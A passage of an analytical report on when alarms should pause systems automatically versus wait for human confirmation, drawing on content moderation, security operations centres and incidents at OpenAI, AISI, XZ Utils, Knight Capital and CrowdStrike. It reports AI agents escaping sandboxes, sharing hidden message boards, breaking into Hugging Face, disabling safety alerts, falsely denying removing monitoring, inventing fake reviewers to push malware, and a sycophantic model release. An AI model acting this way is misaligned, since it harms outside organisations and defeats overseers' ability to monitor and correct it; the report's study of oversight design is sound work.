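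YouTube reduced the effect of the mistakes by assigning more staff to appeals and limiting strikes, the penalties that can eventually close a channel. It generally gave no strike for a video that software had removed without review, unless it was very confident that the video broke its rules. Software could therefore remove videos on its own, which YouTube could reverse, but the lasting penalty mostly required human review.

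In September 2020, the company told the *Financial Times* that it was giving more of the work back to human reviewers. Removals fell to about 7.9 million from July to September. This is consistent with software having removed many videos that reviewers would have kept, but the company used both arrangements during that quarter. The drop also doesn't measure how many harmful videos stayed up longer.

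Facebook had the opposite problem in some areas that year. It relied on people to judge material about suicide and self-injury, and when they were unavailable, the number of such posts it acted on fell from 1.7 million to about 900,000 in a quarter. It had expanded its automatic detection of hate speech, and the number of those posts it acted on rose from 9.6 million to 22.5 million. The amount of harmful material may also have changed, but a fall where responses depended on people and a rise where software could act alone is what one would expect when reviewers are unavailable.

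### False reports that people upheld

YouTube's mistakes were mostly accidental, but attackers can cause wrongful halts on purpose. On 30 November 2021, Twitter announced a rule against posting photos or videos of private individuals without their consent. Far-right activists urged their followers to use it against researchers and journalists who had documented extremists at public events, and Twitter suspended several of the people they reported.

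A few days later, Twitter said it had received many coordinated and malicious reports and that its enforcement teams had made errors. It counted about a dozen wrongful suspensions and reversed them. Human reviewers had been involved in these decisions but did not prevent the mistakes. They were applying a new rule with exceptions for newsworthy material while handling a sudden surge of reports that looked like ordinary complaints.

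A dozen suspensions hardly affect a large platform's overall error rate. But the attackers chose the victims, and they may have wanted only to silence a particular researcher for a day or two.

The same month, Facebook's parent company Meta announced that it had removed a network in Vietnam that had filed hundreds, and in some cases thousands, of complaints against individual critics of the government. A review system that treats the number of complaints as evidence would help such a network silence its targets. Chatbot providers are less exposed because most of their alarms come from their own classifiers, but they could face the same problem wherever they accept reports from the public.

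### What security teams record

Companies' security teams have for decades had people confirm alarms before responding, usually in a security operations centre, where analysts watch for intrusions into computer networks. Alarms can far exceed what the analysts can review. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) uses data from a centre that monitors other organisations. One of these, an educational institution, produced more than 28 million alarms from June 2022 onwards, or at least 28,000 a day. Examining each day's alarms would take nearly 600 people, at ten minutes per alarm.

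Nobody attempts that. The total includes alarms from rules that the centre normally suppresses, and the centre doesn't report most unsuccessful attacks to the customer as incidents. Much of what analysts can find depends on which alarms the centre chooses to suppress.

*SherAgent* (2026) describes another centre, which received thousands of raw alarms a day in December 2025. Its analysts needed 10 to 20 minutes to investigate one serious alarm. The worked example uses 10 minutes, so it may be optimistic. At 20 minutes, the sensitive confirm-first system would need about 46 reviewers instead of 23.

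The researchers also examined 596 alarms in detail. Most of the attacks lasted less than four hours, though a few lasted up to a month. If nobody reviews an alarm until the next day, a typical attack will already be over. A short pause would help with those attacks, while careful investigation would still be useful against the longest ones. More than half of the alarms had not occurred before, so analysts often had no earlier case to guide them.

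Analysts under this pressure find ways to reduce their work. Ndichu and colleagues, in their 2026 survey of research on alarm screening, list suppressing whole groups of alarms with blanket rules, skimming alarms by severity, and relying too much on the software's own scores. Claude Code users who approve commands in advance do something similar. In both cases, a person is still officially involved, but many of the decisions are determined by a rule someone wrote earlier.

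Better software can reduce the load. DeepCASE, one of the systems in the survey, groups similar sequences of events so that an analyst can judge a whole group at once. It cut analysts' workload by about 90% in its evaluation. But one wrong judgement then applies to every sequence in the group, and Ndichu and colleagues note that an attacker might in theory influence the grouping by adding events.

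Security products can also contain attacks automatically. Some use a two-threshold policy to close alarms, pass them to analysts or isolate the affected machine. The survey mentions these products but gives no results for them, so it doesn't show how many attacks automatic containment stops early or how often it disconnects someone doing legitimate work.

In a ten-month field study, 45 analysts sent 3,090 queries to the language model GPT-4, most often to understand commands or write text. They mainly used it to make sense of a case rather than to make high-stakes decisions. The study examined what analysts asked but did not check whether their decisions improved.

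Real operational evidence is scarce in this field. Of the 87 main studies in the survey, only nine used real alarm data or a working deployment, and four of those nine shared authors with the survey. Another 65 used public test data or simulated attacks, and 13 had limited or invented data. Only one study evaluated its method in more than one environment, and very few tested their methods against attackers who adapt to the defence.

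Even real records have a basic weakness as a measure of human review. In *Ruling the Unruly*, an alarm counts as real if the analyst's investigation led to an incident report. When an analyst wrongly dismisses an attack, the records list it as a false alarm, and the analyst appears to have been right. Ndichu and colleagues warn that software trained on tired analysts' decisions can also learn the analysts' biases. A classifier trained on those records may learn to dismiss similar attacks.

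## Incidents in which a person decided whether to stop or escalate

After a serious incident, investigators use the records to find out what staff knew and why they let the activity continue, which can show which alarms staff were wrong to dismiss. These cases are a biased sample, since nobody investigates the alarms that staff were right to dismiss. But some show, hour by hour, how much harm happened while people were deciding.

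### Four alarms at OpenAI

The most detailed account is the technical report OpenAI published in August 2026 about how its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, without the classifiers that protect OpenAI's products. OpenAI meant to keep them off the internet and separate from one another, but they could use an internal server that supplied software packages.

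During training runs in May, agents began leaving each other messages on that server, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both around then, but the activity continued through June.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Agents had gained administrator control of the server the day before, and they used it for another week.

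The server failed late on 4 July because the agents were using it heavily. After another alarm on 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken control of the server. They took it offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and closed the weakness they had found. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face. By 13 July they had run commands on 41 of its servers and copied four private collections of code.

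Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible, and it contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

The alarm that finally led OpenAI to stop the tests came at 12:03 on 19 July and concerned OpenAI's own systems. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets at 14:43, took control of an underlying machine at 15:59 and created a new administrator account at 16:48.

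Pausing the tests at 12:03 would probably have prevented all three. But the alarm was about unusual use of accounts connected with the server, and staff only later linked it to ExploitGym. Software can pause an activity automatically only if it can identify which activity caused the alarm. OpenAI is now building tools that can find and halt tests by type, task or agent.

Stopping everything took much longer. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the main model's family, but on 29 July it found and shut down another version that was still running.

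### What a pause on 27 June would have changed

An automatic pause on 27 June would have stopped the test while staff investigated. It would have delayed some research without affecting any customers, so by the pause-first inequality, pausing was the better choice even if the alarm was probably false.

However, the staff who advised against stopping had already found the message board and the way into the network. If they had reached the same conclusion during a pause, they would have let the agents carry on. They may have found the alarm unremarkable because scanning a network is fairly ordinary in a hacking test. A pause might still have changed their minds, since someone would have had to justify restarting the test rather than just let it run.

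The events of early July are better evidence, because OpenAI did stop the tests then. Staff repaired the server and resumed testing within two days, but OpenAI did not ask why its agents kept looking for faults. The agents quickly found another way out through a previously unknown weakness.

The leaders of the July response did not understand the significance of the message board, although the staff who handled the June alarm had identified it. The rebuild erased the board only as a side effect, and the agents soon created another. The model most involved had also trained while the earlier message board and internet access were available, so pausing the test would not have removed what it had learned.

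A pause on 27 June would therefore probably have prevented the agents' week of control over the server and the failure on 4 July. It would have prevented the Hugging Face breach only if OpenAI had kept the tests paused until it found the second weakness, or had disconnected the sandbox from the server completely. OpenAI cut that connection after the July alarm.

OpenAI's publications differ slightly on how clear the early warnings were. The technical report says some "could have triggered an earlier response", while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they "should have". Fortune (2026) criticised the monitoring for failing to alert the researchers running the test. The June alarm did reach security staff, so the problem was partly who received it and what they passed on.

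### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of models' chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, to more training and testing. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most severe alarms page staff at any hour. OpenAI expects the paged teams to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

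Under the new rule, staff must pause a test unless they have conclusive evidence that the alarm is false. Suppose the people on call on 27 June thought there was a 20% chance that the alarm was serious. If they needed evidence of danger before stopping a test, they might have let it run. Under the new rule they would have to pause it, because being 80% sure isn't conclusive. The drawback is that staff will also pause harmless research when they can't prove quickly enough that it is harmless. OpenAI gives no figure for how often its severe alarms are false, so it's hard to judge how much research the rule will interrupt.

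The rule also depends on someone answering the page. OpenAI is working on software that would end a test if paged staff did not respond quickly. Until that is ready, the activity keeps running if nobody answers the alarm, as it would under any system that requires human confirmation first. OpenAI ultimately aims to make shutdown fully autonomous for severe problems.

If the notification and the decision each take the full 30 minutes, agents have an hour between detection and the pause. On 19 July, the agents read the stored secrets two hours and 40 minutes after the alarm, so a pause after an hour would have come before that. The Hugging Face attack began faster. Agents first obtained internal data from one of Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 on 11 July and shared working credentials with one another at 05:04. A pause after an hour would have come too late to prevent that, but early enough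 to stop the agents before they ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers at 16:07.

### Would the new monitor have helped?

OpenAI says its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The monitor was not running on these tests in July, so OpenAI bases this claim on applying it afterward to records of the agents' actions.

If the breach began at 04:38 on 11 July, the page would have come before 04:38 on 10 July. Agents found 14 Hugging Face credentials at 09:41 on 10 July and shared them. If staff had paused the tests within an hour of the page, they would have stopped the agents before they found the credentials.

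The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One noted that it was attacking Hugging Face with a leaked credential and that this was "arguably unauthorized". A monitor that has access to such text has much better evidence than one limited to network traffic.

But OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitor's detection of this kind of behaviour, so the monitor may do worse on an incident its designers have not studied. The claim also doesn't cover false alarms, and a monitor that paged staff about every long ExploitGym session would have caught this one too.

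According to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI had similarly tested the monitor for its long-running model by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new controls caught far more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI considered what they missed low in severity. This is useful evidence that the company fixed known problems, but weaker evidence of how the monitor will handle new ones.

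Paging staff also does not guarantee that they will stop anything. Staff received an alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and let the test continue. The new monitor would have helped most in combination with the 30-minute rule, which sets out what staff should do when they are unsure.

METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour and found that the agents put less effort into avoiding people than into avoiding automated checks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. This suggests that human review can catch behaviour designed to get past software. It does not suggest that people are harder to deceive, because automated graders decided the agents' scores and the agents may have had little reason to think about people.

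### An automatic stop that failed

On 20 September 2026, a misbehaving agent at OpenAI kept running for hours even though the company had both an automatic stop and a person responding to alarms. The agent was trying to answer a research question in a training run, with access only to a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the network restrictions and used it to question an outside chatbot.

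TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours later. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the failed automatic stop caused confusion about whether the run should have stopped at all.

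| Alarm | What happened | Time from alarm to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Staff advised against stopping the test | No stop in response |
| 5 July | Staff took the package server offline | Same day |
| 19 July | Staff investigated, then began stopping the tests | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| 20 September | The automatic stop failed, and a person stopped the run | About 2 hours 30 minutes |

The September response took less than half as long as the one on 19 July, but staff probably had an easier job, because they did not first have to work out which activity was responsible. If OpenAI classed this alarm as severe enough for the 30-minute rule, staff should have paused the run about two hours sooner.

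The confusion is a form of automation bias. If software normally stops dangerous runs, staff may assume that a run still in progress has passed the software's checks. A sensible remedy is for the software to check whether the run has stopped and, if it hasn't, to page staff again with an explicit instruction to stop it.

The delay seems to have done little harm. After a test question about the capital of France, the agent sent the chatbot 18 more questions, most of them containing clues from its task. But OpenAI had argued that the run was safe on the assumption that the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI abandoned training of that model and paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and run new attacks of its own on the system. This was a drastic response to 18 questions, but it was reasonable given that the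 network restrictions did not work.

### Alarms that reach nobody

In October, two of OpenAI's agents interfered with OpenAI's monitoring. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* reports that on 3 October an employee asked an agent to create test tasks from staff feedback and told it not to send any messages about it. The agent treated this instruction as a reason to switch off automatic alerts to the security team. On 6 October, another agent removed OpenAI's monitoring from a program it was moving, then falsely told the user that it had not.

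The second case also makes the July finding about people less reassuring, because the agent gave a false answer to the one person who could have noticed the problem.

According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026), the two incidents affected nobody outside the company. OpenAI said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation" for the agents' behaviour and was assessing whether its models tend to evade monitoring more generally.

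Ending a test when nobody answers a page doesn't help if the page is never sent. The monitor could instead send a regular signal, from a system the agent cannot change, to show that it is working. Other software could then pause the agent whenever the signal stops. This would sometimes pause harmless work during an ordinary fault, but an agent would no longer gain anything by switching off its monitor.

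In July, agents at OpenAI had already obtained credentials belonging to the monitoring tool that raised the alarm. Operators therefore have to protect an alarm system from the agents being monitored, as they would any other valuable system.

### Telling people outside the company

Staff also have to decide whether to tell the people an incident affects. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, the day it found evidence connecting its agents to the attack, and announced its involvement the next day. OpenAI was much slower in other cases.

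Nolan (2026) reports that a group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki site earlier in the year, in events that closely resembled those leading up to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI confirmed the takeover only after Reuters reported it, and unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about the agents' activity for weeks. TechSpot reports that an agent got around restrictions on an Australian government website for Medicare statistics in June, and that the authorities did not hear about it until September. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records.

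These delays matter because the affected organisation can often respond in ways OpenAI cannot. Hugging Face replaced two stolen credentials before it knew who had taken them. A website owner who does not learn of an intrusion for three months has no reason during that time to look for stolen data or fix the weakness.

OpenAI introduced a disclosure framework on 16 September. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* explains that researchers report incidents to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further. OpenAI intends to disclose some incidents before it finishes investigating them. This is still a confirm-first process, because an incident stays inside the company if those leaders do nothing. They may have a reason to do nothing, since disclosure could embarrass their employer. If the affected organisation were notified automatically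 after a deadline, anyone who wanted to delay would have to act.

The law may not set that deadline. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. But The Next Web points out that those duties begin when a model goes on the market, and that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal one OpenAI never intended to release.

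### The Tumbler Ridge account

Deciding whether to call the police about a user is harder, because reviewers have to predict what a stranger will do. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had described violent scenarios to the chatbot. Human reviewers considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to alert the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the authorities. On 10 February 2026, she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself.

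O’Leary (2026), a vice-president of OpenAI, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. She wrote that the reviewers, based on the information available at the time, had not identified the "credible and imminent planning" that the company required for a referral. The Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) quotes the police confirming that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting.

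The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI staff had disagreed. ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026), which relays that report, says staff discussed whether to tell the police before the company decided that the conversations did not meet its threshold. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a law firm's account of the same reporting, adds that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity, that some wanted to contact the police, and that the company's leaders decided against it.

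The alarm had therefore worked, and the reviewers had taken it seriously enough to close the account. They did not refer the case to the police because it did not meet the threshold for referral. A rule that let any one reviewer make the referral would have sent this case to the police. But a rule like this that suits two reviewers can be far too sensitive for 12. If each reviewer wrongly chose to refer 5% of harmless cases, and their mistakes were independent, 12 reviewers would refer 46% of those cases, compared with about 10% for two.

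OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. It now recognises that someone may be about to commit violence even if they haven't discussed the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that if OpenAI discovered the same account today, it would refer it to the police. The company also promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police and to periodically review the thresholds its software uses to detect possible violence.

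Criteria that catch a case whose outcome is already known are easy to write, but it is harder to know how many other people OpenAI would refer to the police under them. If one in 10,000 users with similar conversations went on to attack someone, and referrals prevented half of those attacks, OpenAI would have to refer 20,000 people to prevent one attack. These numbers are invented, and reviewers may be able to pick out the most dangerous users, but almost any plausible figures would mean referring many people who were never going to hurt anyone.

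Whether that is acceptable depends on what the police do with a referral. Checking existing records and finding nothing may do the person little harm, but sending armed officers to their door may do a great deal. Police may also know of earlier threats or other facts that would make a conversation much more alarming. OpenAI could reasonably set a lower threshold for requesting a discreet check than for warning of an imminent attack, as long as the police treat the two differently.

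The Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded her ChatGPT ban with a second account. paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered this account only after the police released her name. OpenAI's system for recognising banned users who returned had missed her, and the company promised to improve it. A ban may also leave reviewers without later conversations that would have shown the danger growing.

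### Google and the medical photographs

Google's reviewers made the opposite mistake, reporting innocent people to the police. In August 2022, the *New York Times* reported on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his young son's swollen groin the year before because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. His phone automatically copied the photos to Google's servers, where software flagged them as possible child sexual abuse material. After human review, Google reported him and closed his account. Much the same happened to a father in Houston who had taken photos at a doctor's request.

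Police investigated both men and cleared them. In San Francisco, the investigator had trouble reaching the father because the closure had cut off his Google email address and phone number. Google stood by its decision and did not restore his account. It said its reviewers had not seen a rash or redness in the photos and had later found a video in the account that also concerned them.

Google's reviewers judged the same photos as the software, and the photos did not show that they were innocent because a nurse had requested them. Google could have asked the father for an explanation. OpenAI's reviewers also lacked the most important information, but nobody could have told them what the user would do eight months later.

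Asking the user before making a report has a serious drawback, since a real abuser could use the warning to destroy evidence. American law also requires companies to report apparent child abuse material when they find it, so Google could not wait until it was certain. But the law did not require Google to keep the account closed after the police had cleared the father. Google could have suspended the account, preserved its contents and restored it once the investigation ended. The police had investigated more thoroughly than Google's own staff could, and the father had a copy of their report.

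## Incidents in which a person approved a software or model change

A release approval works like a permission prompt, because the old version of the model keeps running until someone approves the new one. This is usually safe, since the operator already knows how the old version behaves, and a week's delay only means that users get the improvement a week later. The person deciding therefore has time to run another test or ask a colleague.

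Leaving a system unchanged until a person approves is less safe when the change fixes a problem. If attackers are already using a weakness, each day without the repair gives them more time to use it. Withdrawing a faulty release is as urgent as confirming a real alarm.

An operator should require two approvals for a release but let any one reviewer order a rollback. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people approved 24% of dangerous changes with the best prompt. If two reviewers each had that error rate and their mistakes were independent, both would approve about 6% of dangerous changes.

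### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. The standard tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

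The company considered holding the update back because of the testers' impressions, but released it because the trial users had responded well. It now calls that decision wrong and doesn't name the people who made it.

OpenAI's trial of the update was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI's trials use the same kind of ratings to compare versions. A model that has learned to please its raters will probably do well in a trial that measures whether they are pleased. The expert testers' unease did not depend on those ratings, so it deserved more weight than a few vague comments would normally get.

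Still, a rule that blocks a release whenever testers feel uneasy would hold up many good updates. Suppose, for illustration, that one update in 20 is harmful, and that testers feel uneasy about 60% of the harmful updates and 20% of the good ones. Out of 100 updates, the rule would block three harmful ones and 19 good ones. That seems reasonable if the good updates are delayed a week while someone designs a test for the suspected problem, but not if they are abandoned.

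OpenAI monitored early use of the model over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April the model was clearly misbehaving. Late that night, staff changed its standing instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new problems. The change to the instructions worked rather like a pause, limiting the damage while staff prepared the full rollback.

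OpenAI then changed its approval process. The safety tests that could block a release had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company promised to explicitly approve each model's behaviour before launch, and to block a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the trial results looked good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy and planned, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before general release.

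### GPT-6.1 Astra

Seventeen months later, on 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that it did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the company did not identify.

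According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model was less likely to become "lazy" when a task got difficult, but OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and reporting its work.

The people who reviewed GPT-6.1 Astra had an easier case to make than the expert testers in 2025, because formal tests showed the new model doing worse than the old one. The earlier testers had only an impression to set against good results. OpenAI was also under heavy scrutiny after its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, which may have influenced the decision not to release the model as much as the new approval rules did. We can't find out how much harm that decision prevented, since the model was never released.

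Refusing a release protects customers, but it does not by itself stop staff from using the model. The Hugging Face incident showed that a company also needs someone to approve internal use.

### The agent that invented a second reviewer

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, one whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The maintainers of such projects, often volunteers, decide which changes to accept.

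The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of several models. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity classifiers, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent apparently mistook a real project for part of its task. It proposed a malicious change and invented people to press the maintainers to accept it, one of whom claimed to have reviewed the code independently. After someone warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and used its second account to dispute the warning. The episode lasted about 34.5 hours, according to the technical report as quoted by Willison.

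The maintainer refused the change. AISI credits the maintainer with catching it, but SC Media (2026) reports that an outsider, Sinan Can Demir, had warned the maintainer about the malware, so the refusal is weaker evidence of what one person can detect alone. The default also helped, because the project was safe as long as the maintainer did nothing, no matter how many invented people asked for the change.

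AISI also had to respond to an alarm, when its security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and ended every run within an hour of the alarm. This was much faster than OpenAI's response on 19 July, but the agents' unauthorised activity had begun on 25 July, three days before the alarm. AISI was relying on general security monitoring because it had nothing designed to watch the test while it ran.

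AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people's vigilance. It is introducing monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions during a test, and staff will have to justify giving agents internet access.

### Two years of pressure on XZ Utils

An earlier attacker succeeded by getting the authority to approve changes to XZ Utils, a set of compression tools. Nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu software packages used it, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). Lasse Collin had maintained it alone in his own time for years, according to LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*.

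In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending Collin harmless and often useful changes. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) shows that the following spring, other accounts increasingly pressured him, complaining about slow progress and calling for a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health issues had limited what he could do, and that xz was an unpaid hobby project. The complaints continued. Many observers now think the attacker created these accounts to pressure him.

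By the end of June 2022, Collin was describing Jia Tan as practically a co-maintainer, and by the end of the year Jia Tan could add code directly. The Intercept (2024) notes that a co-maintainer could do this without anyone's approval. In February 2024, the attacker released a version with a backdoor that would have let them run commands on affected computers without logging in.

Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor on 28 March after noticing that logins were using an unusual amount of processing power. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, attribute the discovery partly to luck. The backdoor had already reached test versions of the Linux systems Debian and Fedora, and Debian went back to an earlier version the same day. The attacker had apparently been preparing for a Red Hat release at the end of April, so Freund found the backdoor about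 a month before it could have spread much further.

The most important difference from the AISI case is probably that the attacker asked Collin to trust a person, and he had months of that person's good work to judge by. The AISI agent asked a maintainer to accept a single inspectable change from a stranger. Checking the early contributions to Collin's project more carefully would not have helped much, because they seem harmless even in hindsight.

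The maintainer in the agent case also heard from an outsider who had examined the change, while the outsiders who pressed Collin in 2022 were apparently working for the attacker. Collin was tired and short of help, and the pressure on him lasted for months. Two cases aren't enough to tell which of these differences mattered.

The agent's failure is therefore weak evidence of how a more patient agent would do. The XZ attacker spent almost two and a half years on one project. Przymus and Durieux warn that automation could simplify such complex, resource-intensive attacks, and an agent could presumably do useful work for many projects at once while it waited for their maintainers to trust it.

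After the AISI incident, security specialists warned against approval processes that depend on one person's judgement (Mitchell, 2026, *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code*). *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* proposes requiring several people to review each software component. This rule would also apply to a trusted maintainer's changes, so it would have removed the privilege the XZ attacker worked so long to get.

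But a project with one unpaid maintainer may have nobody else to ask, and an attacker may volunteer to be the second reviewer. If the attacker controls one of the two reviewers in the earlier example, the share of dangerous changes that get through rises from 6% back to 24%. An honest second reviewer can also miss something. Collin is listed as the person who added a change to XZ in February 2024 that disabled a security feature. He may have overlooked the sabotage, though the attacker could also have forged his name.

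### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A second reviewer would probably have caught the mistake behind the 2012 incident at the American stockbroker Knight Capital, which involved no attacker. In late July, Knight installed new trading software on eight servers, a few at a time. A technician missed one of them, leaving old, defective code in place. Knight did not require anyone to check the work.

According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error on 1 August, starting about an hour and a half before the market opened at 9:30. Nobody acted on the emails, which Knight had not designed as alarms and which staff generally did not read when they arrived.

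Once the market opened, the eighth server turned 212 customer orders into millions of unwanted ones. Knight traded more than 397 million shares in about 45 minutes and eventually lost over $460 million.

Senior staff at Knight noticed the growing positions at the opening but could not quickly tell where the positions came from. The main monitoring tool didn't raise alarms or show the limits that applied, so the person watching had to know them. The account collecting the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to anything that would stop trading automatically. A different part of the company had an automatic shutdown for some of its trading strategies.

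Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which made those servers run the defective code too. The previous version was no longer safe, so software that automatically restored it would have caused the same problem. Disconnecting the system from the market would have stopped the losses from growing, but the company had given its technicians no clear guidance on when to do that.

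The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring a simple double-check could have prevented the disaster. The second technician would only have had to compare eight servers, which is much easier than recognising a disguised attack.

### CrowdStrike and staged release

The security company CrowdStrike had software to check its updates, but the software was faulty. CrowdStrike's product runs on customers' computers and looks for signs of an attack. On 19 July 2024, the company sent Windows computers an update that made the product try to read a 21st piece of data when there were only 20. Computers that received the update crashed.

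CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. The company had trusted its automatic checker, earlier testing and several similar updates that had caused no trouble. None of those updates had used the 21st piece of data, so their success was no evidence that this one would work.

Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had crashed. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that by 29 July, ten days after the update, about 99% as many Windows computers were running its product as before. Limiting how many people first receive a change is especially important when a rollback can't repair the damage.

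In a staged release, the operator gives the change to a small group, waits while software collects measurements such as crashes and false alarms, and then moves on to a larger group. With automatic rollback, software restores the previous version if a measurement passes a set limit, and people decide later whether to try again. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of its customers' computers and waited two hours, the other 99% would not have crashed.

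Before the incident, CrowdStrike released new versions of its main software in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind. It did neither for the faster updates it used to respond to new threats. After the incident, it began releasing those in stages too, with a waiting period between stages, and gave customers more control over when to install the updates.

Staging slows down protection as well as mistakes. Let *q* be the probability that an update is faulty, *D* the damage if everyone receives a faulty one, and *C* the harm from delaying a good one. With a first group of 1%, staging is better when

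0.99*qD* > (1 − *q*)*C*

If one update in 1,000 is faulty and a faulty one would do 10,000 units of damage, staging is worthwhile as long as the delay does less than about 9.9 units of damage. The delay might do more than that when an operator is updating a classifier against a widespread attack, and the operator could then shorten the waiting period. Skipping the first group is harder to justify, because a crash like CrowdStrike's shows up within minutes.

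### Where a person still adds something

Automatic rollback works only if the fault appears in an early group and the software measures it. The four faulty changes differed greatly in how well they met these conditions.

| Change | From release or first harm to withdrawal or stop | What revealed the fault | Would automatic checks on an early group have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | About four days | Users' reactions and internal monitoring | Probably not, since the small trial looked good |
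| XZ Utils backdoor | 33 days | One developer's curiosity about slow logins | Unlikely |
| Knight Capital's software | About 45 minutes | Millions of unwanted orders | Yes, if the group had handled the new kind of order |
| CrowdStrike's update | 78 minutes | Crashes | Yes |

Knight installed its software in stages, but the trading programme that used it began only on 1 August, so the earlier stages could not expose the fault. A staged release can expose such a fault only if the early group uses the change as everyone else will.

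Rare harm is also hard to find in a small group. If a new model gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 100,000, a trial of 10,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of including an example. A trial of a million conversations would include ten on average, but software would still have to recognise them. A backdoor is even harder to find, because it may do nothing noticeable until the attacker uses it.

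People are most useful before a release, when they can look for problems that nobody has built a measurement for. OpenAI's expert testers did this in 2025, as did Freund when he investigated an oddity that had passed automatic checks. An operator can't rely on having someone like Freund, but can give testers the time to investigate and the authority to delay a release.

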